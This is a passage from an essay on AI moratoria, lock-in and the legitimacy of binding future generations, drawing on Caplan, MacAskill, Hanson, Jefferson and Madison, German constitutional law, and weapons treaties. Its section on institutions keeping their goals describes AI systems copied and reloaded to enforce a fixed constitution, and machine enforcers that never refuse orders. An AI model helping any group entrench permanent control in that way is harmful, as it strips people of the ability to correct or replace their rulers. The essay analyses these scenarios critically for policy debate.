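A moratorium keeps options open only if it holds while people still need it and ends when they no longer do. These requirements conflict. Companies that dislike a restriction will try to have it repealed, so a rule that a simple majority can lift gives weak protection. Suppose a legislature must renew a ban on superintelligence every five years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. The ban then has only about a 35% chance of passing all ten renewals over fifty years, and a single lapse might give someone enough time to build superintelligence. But if the ban could never be repealed, any mistakes in it would be permanent. This dilemma is behind MacAskill's lock-in paradox.

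The dilemma is worse if power can become permanent in practice, even if the law allows repeal. Some writers think it could, especially with AI, while Hanson expects any institution without competitors to decay.

### Caplan on a world with no outsiders

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human behaviour as well as stay in power. The main totalitarian governments did not last long, and Caplan asks whether such governments are inherently short-lived or the world was lucky. He thinks luck had a lot to do with it, though he has few cases to go on and counts the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one.

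Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes softened only under their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng moved China towards a market economy. They made these changes because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because economic failure forced them to. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

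Caplan thinks leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with those countries, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then learn little from them and fall behind, until those countries could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would not face this choice, because its leaders would have no better society to compare with their own and no rivals to threaten them if it stagnated. Stagnation might even make it safer, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

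Technology could also solve the problem of succession. Caplan worries about brain scans that could expose secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and about longer lives for its leaders. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition forever. He is less worried about surveillance, because earlier regimes kept people afraid without much of it.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. He admits that the numbers involve guesswork, but 25% is 250 times 0.1%, so he evidently thinks most of the danger comes from political unification.

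His chapter also shows how a narrow mandate might widen. Governments might tire of negotiating one environmental treaty at a time and create a single global agency. Environmental policy affects most of the economy, so an agency strong enough to do its job would end up deciding much of what national governments now decide. An agency for preventing dangerous AI could expand similarly, from chips to electricity supply and then to what researchers may publish.

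Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could justify a world government that later turned totalitarian. He accepts that a small chance of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But a totalitarian government might be bad at preventing catastrophes, because its officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

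Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger was that it might become totalitarian once no free country remained outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that voter ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, would be worse in a global one. Voters might therefore be slow to notice a shift toward totalitarianism.

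### Institutions that keep their original goals

Caplan's regimes are vulnerable whenever power passes to a new leader, but an institution run by AI might never need to replace its leaders. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They count a feature of the world as locked in once people can be much less uncertain about its long-run outcome, even if the feature is still changing.

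MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A power that dominated the world and wanted to preserve a constitution could proceed as follows:

1. Train a highly capable AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put that AI in charge of the country, or build every police and military machine to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that do not.
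3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check the systems now in charge, whose goals may have shifted as they learned.

MacAskill compares the check against the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

Copying is so effective because a majority of the copies is unlikely to become corrupt at the same time. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in any year, independently of the others, and that the institution repairs all its copies every year to match the majority. A single copy would last 100 years on average. With three copies, a majority would become corrupt in the same year about once in 3,400 years, and with nine, about once in 80 million years.

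Copying also preserves mistakes. If the institution's designers defined slavery badly, or if training gave the AI a slightly different goal from the one they intended, the institution would restore the error every time it checked. Comparing copies can reveal corruption that arises independently in some of them, but not a flaw they all share. The scheme also assumes that engineers can reliably give a very capable AI the goal they want, which nobody yet knows how to do.

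Loyal enforcement would matter as much as stored goals. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas machines built to obey a constitution would not refuse. MacAskill thinks a dictator might not even need to watch the population, since the dictator could have new people designed to be supporters. Assadi imagines rival powers using machines to enforce treaties. A treaty against dangerous AI enforced this way could be as hard to undo as such a dictatorship, even if its terms turned out to be wrong.

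Holden Karnofsky, who worries about lock-in, lists it in *Weak point in "most important century"* as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### How a short period of control becomes a long one

A government could start making its power permanent before it had any of the technology for doing so. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" because at some point the rulers add years of secure rule faster than the years pass.

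Suppose the rulers have a 10% risk of losing power in each of these ever longer periods. They would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, the same as the ban that needs ten renewals, but because each period is twice as long as the one before, the ten would last 10,230 years. The rulers would still almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk also halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing it. Permanent rule is therefore possible only if the risk shrinks fast enough that all the future risks add up to a finite total.

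Control can grow in scope as well as duration. In Forethought's examples, a group might begin by keeping itself in office and only later fix particular laws, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal norms that gradually lead to many more. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* adds that this could happen without anyone having a long-term plan. A government could therefore adopt a narrow, temporary restriction, and the chance to stop it from growing could pass before anyone had the technology to make it permanent.

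Nearly every past attempt to control the future has failed, but MacAskill argues that this does not rule out lasting control. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, made mistakes, faced disruptive new inventions, or met interference from outsiders. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove each of these causes. For example, once people had invented almost everything they could, no new weapon or communication medium would be left to unsettle a regime.

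### Why institutions decay

Hanson doubts that an all-powerful ruler is the most likely way for values to stop changing. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he complains that MacAskill mixes up two processes: an immortal power taking over the world and forbidding any deviation, and competition in a stable world gradually settling on whichever values spread best. A law that stopped anyone from seizing power would prevent only the takeover.

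He doubts that such a power would last mainly because of what he calls rot. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Rot*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says that many kinds of systems either grow and improve or decay, and he agrees with her that the same system often does first one and then the other. For example, programmers patch old software for one new purpose after another until every change risks breaking something else and they find it easier to start again. Firms often become rigid with age too, but an industry can keep improving because new firms replace old ones. A world government would have no competitor to replace it.

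Hanson thinks minds may have the same problem. In *The Age of Em*, he expects even uploaded people to become less flexible as they gain experience, so an immortal ruler might stay alive while becoming steadily worse at ruling. The ruler could return to an earlier copy of himself, as MacAskill's institution would do with its AI. But that copy would know nothing of what had happened since it was saved, and teaching it would start to make it less flexible again.

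Those who fear that a world government would be permanent and those who expect it to decay could both be right, because a government can get worse at almost everything and still keep power as long as nobody is strong enough to remove it. This fits Caplan's history, in which Communist rule was very secure when its results were worst. If a world government decayed this way, its people would suffer from the decline but remain under its rule. A watchdog with a short list of duties might also stop keeping to that list while it was still armed, and long before anyone could disarm it.

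The police, or the machines that do their work, might decay instead. The government would then fall, but perhaps only after failing to stop the catastrophe it existed to prevent. Anyone who relies on decay to protect against tyranny has to hope that the means of control fail before the safety inspections do.

The two views may also apply to different periods. Decay does most harm while circumstances keep changing, and Hanson thinks a world government would no longer need to adapt once nothing was left to invent. A government that banned new technology could end the need to adapt before then, much as Caplan's stagnant world state would. A broad restriction on technology could therefore have the side effect of making whoever enforces it harder to replace.

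We cannot settle this question from history, because no institution has ever existed without competitors. *Stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime seeking permanence would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, which no totalitarian state has come close to doing.

### How long constitutions and emergency powers last

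Better evidence exists about more ordinary attempts to bind the future. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that half last no longer than about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, were more detailed, or involved more groups in society. The finding about amendment suggests that making a constitution hard to change can shorten its life, because people who cannot change one clause may replace the whole document. Calm politics could also explain part of this link, by making it easier both to agree on amendments and to keep a constitution.

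If the risk were the same every year, a constitution with a 19-year half-life would have about a 3.6% chance of being replaced each year. If AI removed three-quarters of that risk, the half-life would rise only to 76 years. To give a constitution an even chance of lasting a million years, AI would have to remove about 99.998% of the risk. MacAskill's mechanisms therefore have to remove almost all of the risk or keep reducing it over time.

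Rulers can outlast constitutions, however. Rafael Trujillo dominated the Dominican Republic for 31 years and went through several constitutions. Rulers can also get round a constitution without replacing it. Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) that, since 2000, about a third of presidents who reached the end of their permitted time in office had tried to stay on. When these attempts failed, popular resistance was usually the reason, and courts seldom stopped them.

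Expiry dates in laws, known as sunset clauses, have a mixed record. In 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lapsed in 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 needed renewal after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. But most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended in 2022, after the two years Parliament had set.

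Emergency powers can last for decades. Under a US law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. France ended the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of 2015 after two years and six extensions, but by then its parliament had written several of the special powers into ordinary law.

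These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they do not show how often temporary powers outlive their purpose. They do suggest that how long a measure lasts depends partly on whom it restrains. The US ban on certain semi-automatic rifles, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed on schedule because its opponents only had to block a renewal. Surveillance powers last longer because the officials who use them ask to keep them. A ban on advanced AI would restrain companies and give officials new powers to inspect and monitor. If both patterns held, the monitoring would continue after the ban lapsed.

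Such data are a reasonable guide to the next few decades, while people still write, enforce and resist the rules. A law like the Sanders–Casar bill would depend on the same courts and elections as earlier laws. The data are a much weaker guide to institutions run with advanced AI, because many constitutions and rulers have fallen for reasons that AI might remove, such as the death of a leader or an army's refusal to obey. Popular resistance, which stopped most of the presidents who failed in Versteeg's study, might achieve little against machines. But AI could also help citizens spot abuses and organise against them.

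Faster technological change would weaken the comparison further. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that pace, about fifty years' worth of technological change would happen before a law came up for its five-year review.

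### Safeguards and the failures they invite

An expiry date stops a bad rule from surviving through inertia, since someone has to argue for it again. But renewal can become routine, or a necessary ban can lapse because legislators are busy with something else. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes making each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. A simple majority could extend them for about two months, after which renewal would need 60% of the legislature, then 70%, then 80%. This is almost the reverse of lock-in escape velocity, because holding on to power gets harder with time. But just over a fifth of the legislature could eventually end an emergency measure that was still needed. A government might therefore apply Ackerman's rule to the power to search and monitor people, and let an ordinary majority renew the ban itself.

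A narrow mandate guards against the expansion that Caplan describes. Inspectors who may examine only very large computing centres have no excuse to read private messages. But developers will look for designs that fall just outside the mandate, and inspectors will have no authority over dangers it doesn't list, so they will ask for a broader one, with some justification. Forethought concedes that its nightwatchmen would face the same difficulty. A court could decide whether each extension was justified, but judges would need enough technical knowledge to question what the inspectors told them.

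Dividing enforcement among several bodies makes it harder for any one of them to abuse its power. It also lets each block the others. Suppose that a body has a 5% chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown when a project is safe, and a 10% chance of missing the danger when it is not. If the bodies make their mistakes independently, the results depend heavily on how many must agree:

| Who can order a shutdown | Safe project wrongly stopped | Dangerous project missed |
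|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 5% | 10% |
| Two bodies, both must agree | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two bodies, either can act | 9.75% | 1% |
| Three bodies, any two must agree | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring two bodies to agree before shutting down a project protects people from wrongful shutdowns, but it lets through nearly twice as many dangerous projects as a single body would. Requiring a majority of three bodies leads to fewer of both errors than relying on one. But it would be useless against a president who appointed all three, and it might be too slow in an emergency that lasted only hours.

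Three bodies that all relied on the same AI model would be no safer than one, because they could all fail together. Using systems that different teams build in different ways is meant to prevent this, but it costs more, and the systems may interpret the same rule differently, leaving nobody sure what the law requires. Real independence may also be hard to achieve, since AI systems that learn from much the same text can share errors even when rival companies build them.

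Caplan would go further and keep governments themselves separate. Competing governments give people somewhere to emigrate to and let everyone compare the results of different policies. He thinks countries can get the benefits of trade without political union. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) makes a related criticism of MacAskill, that he treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity. It argues that such diversity does not require permanent war. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse do propose one measure of this kind, spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no single group controls them.

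Keeping governments separate would address Hanson's worry as well as Caplan's, because a healthy state could replace or outdo one that had decayed. But any of them could refuse to enforce a worldwide ban. That risk may be acceptable for AI as long as building it takes enormous data centres, which other countries can see and inspect. A refusal would be much more dangerous for a ban on the easily made germs that worry Bostrom.

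## Who may bind people not yet born

Even a government that chooses a sound aim, writes a narrow rule and enforces it fairly may lack the authority to impose that rule on people who will live a century from now. Those people have no vote today, and by the time they can object, the legislators who bound them will be dead. Two of America's founders argued about this by letter during the Constitution's first year in force.

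### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson began the argument in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He took it as self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use a property and enjoy its produce without owning it. Jefferson reasoned that if a man could burden his land with debts that outlasted him, he could spend the income of several generations, and the land would then belong to the dead. He applied the same reasoning to whole societies, and compared two generations to two independent nations.

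He then calculated when a generation's authority runs out. Using a French table of deaths by age, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. It would have 348,417 adults over 21 at any time, and half of them would be dead after 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no public debt, constitution or law could bind anyone for longer. Enforcing a law after that, he wrote, would be "an act of force, and not of right".

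Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations are free because they can repeal laws they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way of repeal, so a law that expires is easier for people to control than one they have to repeal.

The 19-year term depends on how long people live. In a rich country today it would be about 35 years, because half of the present adults will still be alive then, and if nobody died of old age it might never end. The French philosopher Condorcet, who proposed a 20-year limit, gave a reason that applies better to long lives. He thought a law lost its authority once the people who had accepted it no longer made up most of the nation. In a fast-growing population of uploads, they could become a minority within weeks.

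Jefferson's principle also limits what the living may do. Someone with a usufruct may pick the fruit but not cut down the orchard. A generation that built machines nobody could later control would take more from its successors than most laws could. By Jefferson's reasoning, a generation may therefore forbid itself to do irreversible damage, and the ban becomes illegitimate only if it outlives the people who made it.

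### Consent by leaving a law alone

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison argued that the living inherit the improvements made by the dead as well as the bare earth, and owe something in return. For example, a nation may borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed its descendants for generations, and Jefferson's limit of 19 years may be too short to repay the loan. Madison thought fairness required only that the living not owe more than they had received.

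Madison's test, whether later people benefit enough to justify the burden placed on them, is useful for judging a restriction. If self-modifying machines would have killed everyone, the benefit of banning them would justify almost any burden, but if the machines would have been harmless, later people bear the burden for no benefit. Legislators can't know today which is true, but their successors might, so the test is a reason to let those successors reassess the ban.

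He also saw practical problems with laws that expire. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, because nobody would know which rights would survive, and people would fight over what should replace the laws. A ban on advanced AI with an expiry date might have a similar problem, because developers could spend its last years buying chips and hiring engineers, then lobby hard for it to lapse.

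Madison preferred to treat silence as consent. He argued that political society could hardly exist otherwise, since even majority rule rests on an agreement that everyone must at some point have accepted, and people who grow up under it never vote on it. Yet he liked Jefferson's idea as a "salutary curb on the living generation" and hoped lawmakers would remember it when tempted to burden their successors.

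The pamphleteer Thomas Paine instead objected to laws declared unrepealable. Edmund Burke had defended the English settlement of 1688 by quoting Parliament's promise that the people submitted themselves and their posterity for ever. Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* that "Man has no property in man", and that no generation owns the ones that follow. He accepted old laws that the living could repeal and had chosen to keep, but he argued that nobody can show consent to a law declared unrepealable by leaving it alone. Age would not make such a law legitimate either. In his later *Dissertation on the First Principles of Government*, he wrote of hereditary rule that a thing with no right to begin has no right to continue.

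The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would satisfy Paine, since a later Congress could repeal it, but by Jefferson's reasoning it would lapse after one generation. Both men would reject a ban that nobody could repeal. For rules that can be repealed only with difficulty, the degree of difficulty matters. If repeal takes two-thirds of the votes, a rule can survive even when 60% of people want to abolish it, so its survival is not evidence that they consent to it.

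### Ulysses and his crew

Some constitutional theorists think binding later people can make them freer. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government by consent can be compatible with a convention that settled matters before most of the governed were born. According to the summary in Kis (2009), *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answered that a group cannot decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding. If every vote reopened the question of who may vote and how to count the votes, nobody would reach a result. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore enable their successors to make decisions together that they otherwise could not.

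The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that this is only a decision about procedure. Precommitment in the strict sense means making yourself unable to make a particular choice. The standard example is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. Waldron thinks constitutions differ from this in two ways. Ulysses knew he would go mad, but later citizens may be sane and simply disagree with the founders. Judges also have to use their own judgement to interpret vague principles, whereas Ulysses' crew carried out an exact order.

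Kis replies that people can have reason to bind themselves even if they don't expect to lose their minds, because some procedures lead to correct decisions more often than others and it can be sensible to commit to a more reliable one. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against parliaments, because representatives often disagree with the voters and decide for themselves.

A ban on machines that redesign their successors without human approval falls between setting a procedure and making a particular choice. If such machines would take decisions away from people, the ban protects self-government much as a law against coups does, and Holmes's argument supports it. But if they would only lead people to live differently, the ban settles a question that later voters could have settled themselves.

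The Ulysses analogy also depends on the earlier self being wiser. With technology, later people are usually wiser because they will have seen more evidence. An exception would be a generation whose motives someone had edited so that it could no longer reconsider. Its ancestors would then have some claim to better judgment.

The political theorist Jon Elster did much to make Ulysses the standard example of self-binding, but later came to doubt it. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and notes that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Someone who hands over his car keys before a party restricts his own choices that evening. But legislators who permanently ban a technology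 give up little themselves if it would not have arrived in their lifetimes. The people who would have had it lose it, and they had no part in the decision.

Binding a ruler can go wrong even when he binds himself. Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, cited the Persians as proof that a state can make laws which even its king cannot repeal. His example comes from the Book of Daniel, in which officials trap Daniel by persuading King Darius to sign a decree. Darius spends a day looking for a way to save Daniel, but nobody may alter the law, so he sends him to the lions, where a miracle saves him.

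The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld offers another defence in *Freedom and Time*. He argues that a nation governs itself by making lasting commitments and living up to them, rather than by obeying whatever people want at the moment. A person does the same by keeping a marriage or a vocation going. This explains why citizens can regard an old constitution as their own. It does much less to justify a worldwide ban, because no single nation made the commitment, and the people of the year 3000 may feel no kinship with us. A commitment also has to be one that people could break, so forced compliance doesn't count as keeping one.

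### Whether the unborn can be wronged

If a restriction turns out to be a mistake, the people born under it seem to be its victims. The essay *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* gives the example of descendants who think the best life is one spent in a digital pod, in a simulated world with an AI companion. To us this looks like imprisonment. The essay raises the question of whether preventing it would protect something valuable or interfere in a choice that isn't ours.

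The philosopher Derek Parfit popularized a difficulty with such complaints in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A law that changes the economy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or so, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the law.

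A woman born in 2150 under a ban on self-modifying machines might wish she could merge her mind with one. But she can't say she would have been better off without the ban, because without it she would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, the ban seems not to have made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

The non-identity problem causes just as much trouble for supporters of restriction. If we allow the machines and leave a poorer, duller world, the people born into it will also owe their existence to our choice. The argument that we must ban the machines for our descendants' sake then fails for the same reason, unless those descendants' lives would be so bad that it would be better never to have lived. If humanity went extinct, there would be no descendants to have a complaint.

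Several objections don't depend on comparing one person's life with another life she might have had. The simplest comes from people already alive. A child who is five today exists whatever legislators do next year, and may live under the rule for eighty years. She can make the ordinary objection that it makes her life worse.

Another objection concerns enforcement. The woman born in 2150 would not exist without a law passed long before, but her existence does not depend on the police enforcing that law when she is thirty. If they stopped, she would still exist and would have more choices. The non-identity problem is therefore a better defence for the people who pass a restriction than for those who keep it in force, and the longer a rule lasts, the more people can complain that it has not been lifted. This objection is especially serious for an unamendable rule, since its purpose is to stop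 anyone lifting it. If machines enforced the rule, there might be no living person to whom she could complain.

People can also suffer a wrong without being made worse off. A woman born into slavery may have parents who met only because slave traders brought them to the same plantation. She would not exist without slavery, but the man who owns her still wrongs her. A future citizen might similarly object to being ruled by people who gave her no say, even if their rule did her no harm. Kis writes that a community which systematically discriminates against some of its members splits into rulers and ruled. If the living fix everything important for ever, they create that split between generations.

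Parfit looked for a principle for comparing outcomes that does not depend on whom they harm. If one policy leads to ten billion people living well and another to ten billion different people living badly, the first is better even though nobody gains by it. Most people accept this when the two populations are the same size, and a legislator can use it to argue for or against a restriction. But judging one outcome better than another does not give anyone the authority to bring it about.

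### Law that already limits the future

Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 Basic Law is the best-known clause that no parliament may amend. It forbids any amendment that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in legislation, or the basic principles of human dignity and democracy. The drafters had seen Hitler take dictatorial power through an act that passed with the required two-thirds majority. Their clause limits what later majorities may do in order to preserve majority rule. The German people can still replace the Basic Law, because Article 146 says it will cease to apply when they freely adopt a new constitution.

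The United States came close to adopting a much worse restriction. In March 1861, hoping to prevent civil war, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to interfere with slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant. Its drafters were as sure of their duty as the Germans were in 1949. But the German clause protects elections and rights that later Germans can use to oppose nearly anything, including other parts of the Basic Law, while the American clause would have protected a practice that denied its victims any say.

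Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, considered people's future freedom in a 2021 case about climate law. The law, passed in 2019, required emissions to fall 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but included too little detail about what would happen afterwards. Several groups challenged it, including young people and residents of the German coast. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, the court agreed that part of the law violated their rights.

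The court reasoned that any given limit on warming allows only a fixed amount of further emissions, because carbon dioxide is practically impossible to remove from the air on a large scale. Suppose a country has 100 units left and emits 10 a year. If it starts cutting at once by equal yearly amounts, it has 20 years to reach zero. If it waits eight years, it has only 20 units left and must reach zero within four. Nearly everything people do causes some emissions, so such a sudden stop would restrict almost every kind of freedom. The court held that legislators may not push the burden onto later years in this way, and that basic rights protect freedom over time.

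Germany's Constitutional Court told parliament to set out the path for emissions cuts after 2030 by the end of 2022, early enough for people and firms to adapt. It did not order deeper cuts before 2030, but within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65%. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) draws the general lesson that freedom includes future freedom, and that people can demand a proportionate share of it over time.

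The order also shows why courts can't easily protect the unborn. The state has a duty to protect future generations, but according to the Federal Constitutional Court the unborn do not yet have rights of their own. The case succeeded because the complainants were alive and expected to live past 2030. Nobody could bring such a case today against a restriction that would begin to hurt people only in 200 years.

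Supporters of a ban on self-improving AI could use the court's reasoning, since a lax policy now might leave later generations with no choices at all. Opponents could use it too, because an unnecessary ban also shifts a burden onto later generations. The court said that even under uncertainty, legislators must heed sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm. It had decades of measurements to rely on, whereas people dispute whether the signs about self-improving AI are reliable enough.

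### Two versions of one ban

German judges, and many others since, decide whether a law restricts freedom too much by asking four questions:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the government pursuing something it is allowed to pursue?
2. **Suitability.** Does the law help to achieve that aim?
3. **Necessity.** Would a milder measure work equally well?
4. **Balance.** Is the gain large enough to justify the burden on those affected?

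A government could ban anyone from building a machine that redesigns its successors without human approval. It could put the ban in a clause that nobody may ever amend, or pass it for 20 years, after which parliament could renew it.

| Question | Permanent ban | Renewable 20-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Preventing catastrophe qualifies, but the drafters must also explain why they distrust every later parliament | Preventing catastrophe qualifies |
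| Suitability | It helps for as long as somebody enforces it | **Hardest step:** it may only postpone the danger |
| Necessity | A repealable ban is milder, but might lapse too soon | Licences and inspections are milder, but might be too weak |
| Balance | **Hardest step:** later people can never correct a mistake | The burden is heavy but comes up for review |

Bostrom warns that AI might advance explosively once a pause ends, which casts doubt on the suitability of the 20-year ban. A German court would probably still find the ban suitable, because a law need only help somewhat toward its aim. A legislator should require more, such as a research programme that runs for as long as the ban does.

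Under both versions, a national ban on dangerous machines may achieve almost nothing if another country builds one. The German climate law did not have this problem, because each tonne of emissions that Germany avoids reduces warming slightly. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany couldn't excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions.

A permanent ban may pass the necessity test, which it fails only if a milder measure would work equally well. A renewable ban gives the same protection for the first 20 years and is easier to undo, but a supporter of the permanent ban can fairly reply that a ban which might lapse does not work equally well. Opponents would then have to argue that the permanent ban fails on balance.

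Suppose there is a 50% chance that the machines will still be dangerous in 20 years, and that if they are, parliament has a 20% chance of wrongly letting the ban lapse. A permanent ban would prevent a disaster in 10% of cases, but in the 50% where the machines have become safe, it would deny everyone a useful technology forever. On these invented figures, permanence is worth it only if the disaster would be more than five times as bad as losing the technology. If the danger persisted through five renewals, each with the same 20% risk of a wrongful lapse, the overall chance of a lapse would rise to 67%, and the disaster would need to be only about one and a half times as bad.

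Many people would say that extinction is far worse than that, so the calculation doesn't refute a permanent ban. It does show that the ban depends on guesses about a distant danger, and an unamendable clause would stop later people from replacing those guesses with evidence. The clause would also lock in today's wording, though in 300 years people may disagree about whether an uploaded mind counts as a human who can give approval. A renewable ban that took a large majority to end would keep much of the protection against a careless lapse while leaving these questions open.

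### Who would have to agree now

The unborn can't consent, so at most we can ask for the agreement of people alive today. In a democracy, a majority is normally enough. Polls suggest that most Americans want some restraint on AI, but not what kind. In 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. About 80% said it should and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, but the question didn't ask about a ban.

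The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults later that year. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a moratorium, so a legislator can't use it to determine which version has public consent. A better survey would describe the permanent ban to half its sample and the 20-year ban to the other half.

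A majority in one country also has no obvious right to decide for the rest of the world. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a dictator's signature is poor evidence of what his people want. If a ban needed the consent of every member of the United Nations, Tuvalu could block it on behalf of about 10,000 people. A majority of the 193 members, on the other hand, could represent less than a tenth of the world's population. A few rules of international law, such as the prohibitions of slavery and genocide, bind every state, but they do so because states as a whole came to accept them.

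Even if all states agreed to a restriction, some people would still want the future it excluded. Some hope to become posthuman, and Faggella's followers want a worthy machine to take over. Giving each of them a veto would make any restriction impossible and let a few people expose everyone else to the consequences without their consent. A requirement of unanimous consent would also rule out building the machine, because other people would object.

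If outvoted, people who wanted the machine can keep arguing under a temporary ban and may win the next vote, whereas people who opposed it may have no way back once it exists. That is a strong reason to let a majority impose such a ban. But a 20-year ban is permanent for a 75-year-old with a disease that better AI might have cured. Those who impose the ban owe people in that position at least an honest attempt to find out whether it is still needed, and a way to demand an early review.

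## What past and present attempts at restraint show

Governments and scientists have tried to keep several technologies out of use. These attempts can be compared by which future each was meant to prevent, whether it held, how compliance was checked, and what people gave up for it. The bans on biological weapons, gene editing and nuclear power are old enough for their results to be examined, but attempts to restrain advanced AI are still mostly proposals and short pauses.

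### Biological weapons

The governments that drew up the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 wanted to rule out a future in which armies spread disease on purpose. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except in types and amounts that peaceful purposes justify. Almost every state has now joined.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Foreign governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

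The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so a state that suspected another of cheating could do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the US government rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The later treaty on chemical weapons does have inspectors, and they confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria had kept using chemical weapons after it joined, so inspectors evidently find it harder to detect hidden weapons than to verify declared ones.

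Most members gave up little by joining the ban on biological weapons. President Nixon had already renounced America's in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable and the country had nuclear weapons anyway. Doctors can still study the same germs. Most members would probably have gone without these weapons even if there were no treaty, so the ban is weak evidence that treaties can stop states from getting something they badly want.

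### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any descendants inherit the change. Some people want to ban it because untested edits could injure children, while others also want to prevent a future in which parents design their descendants. Bans on heritable editing are among the few existing bans that affect what kinds of people there will be.

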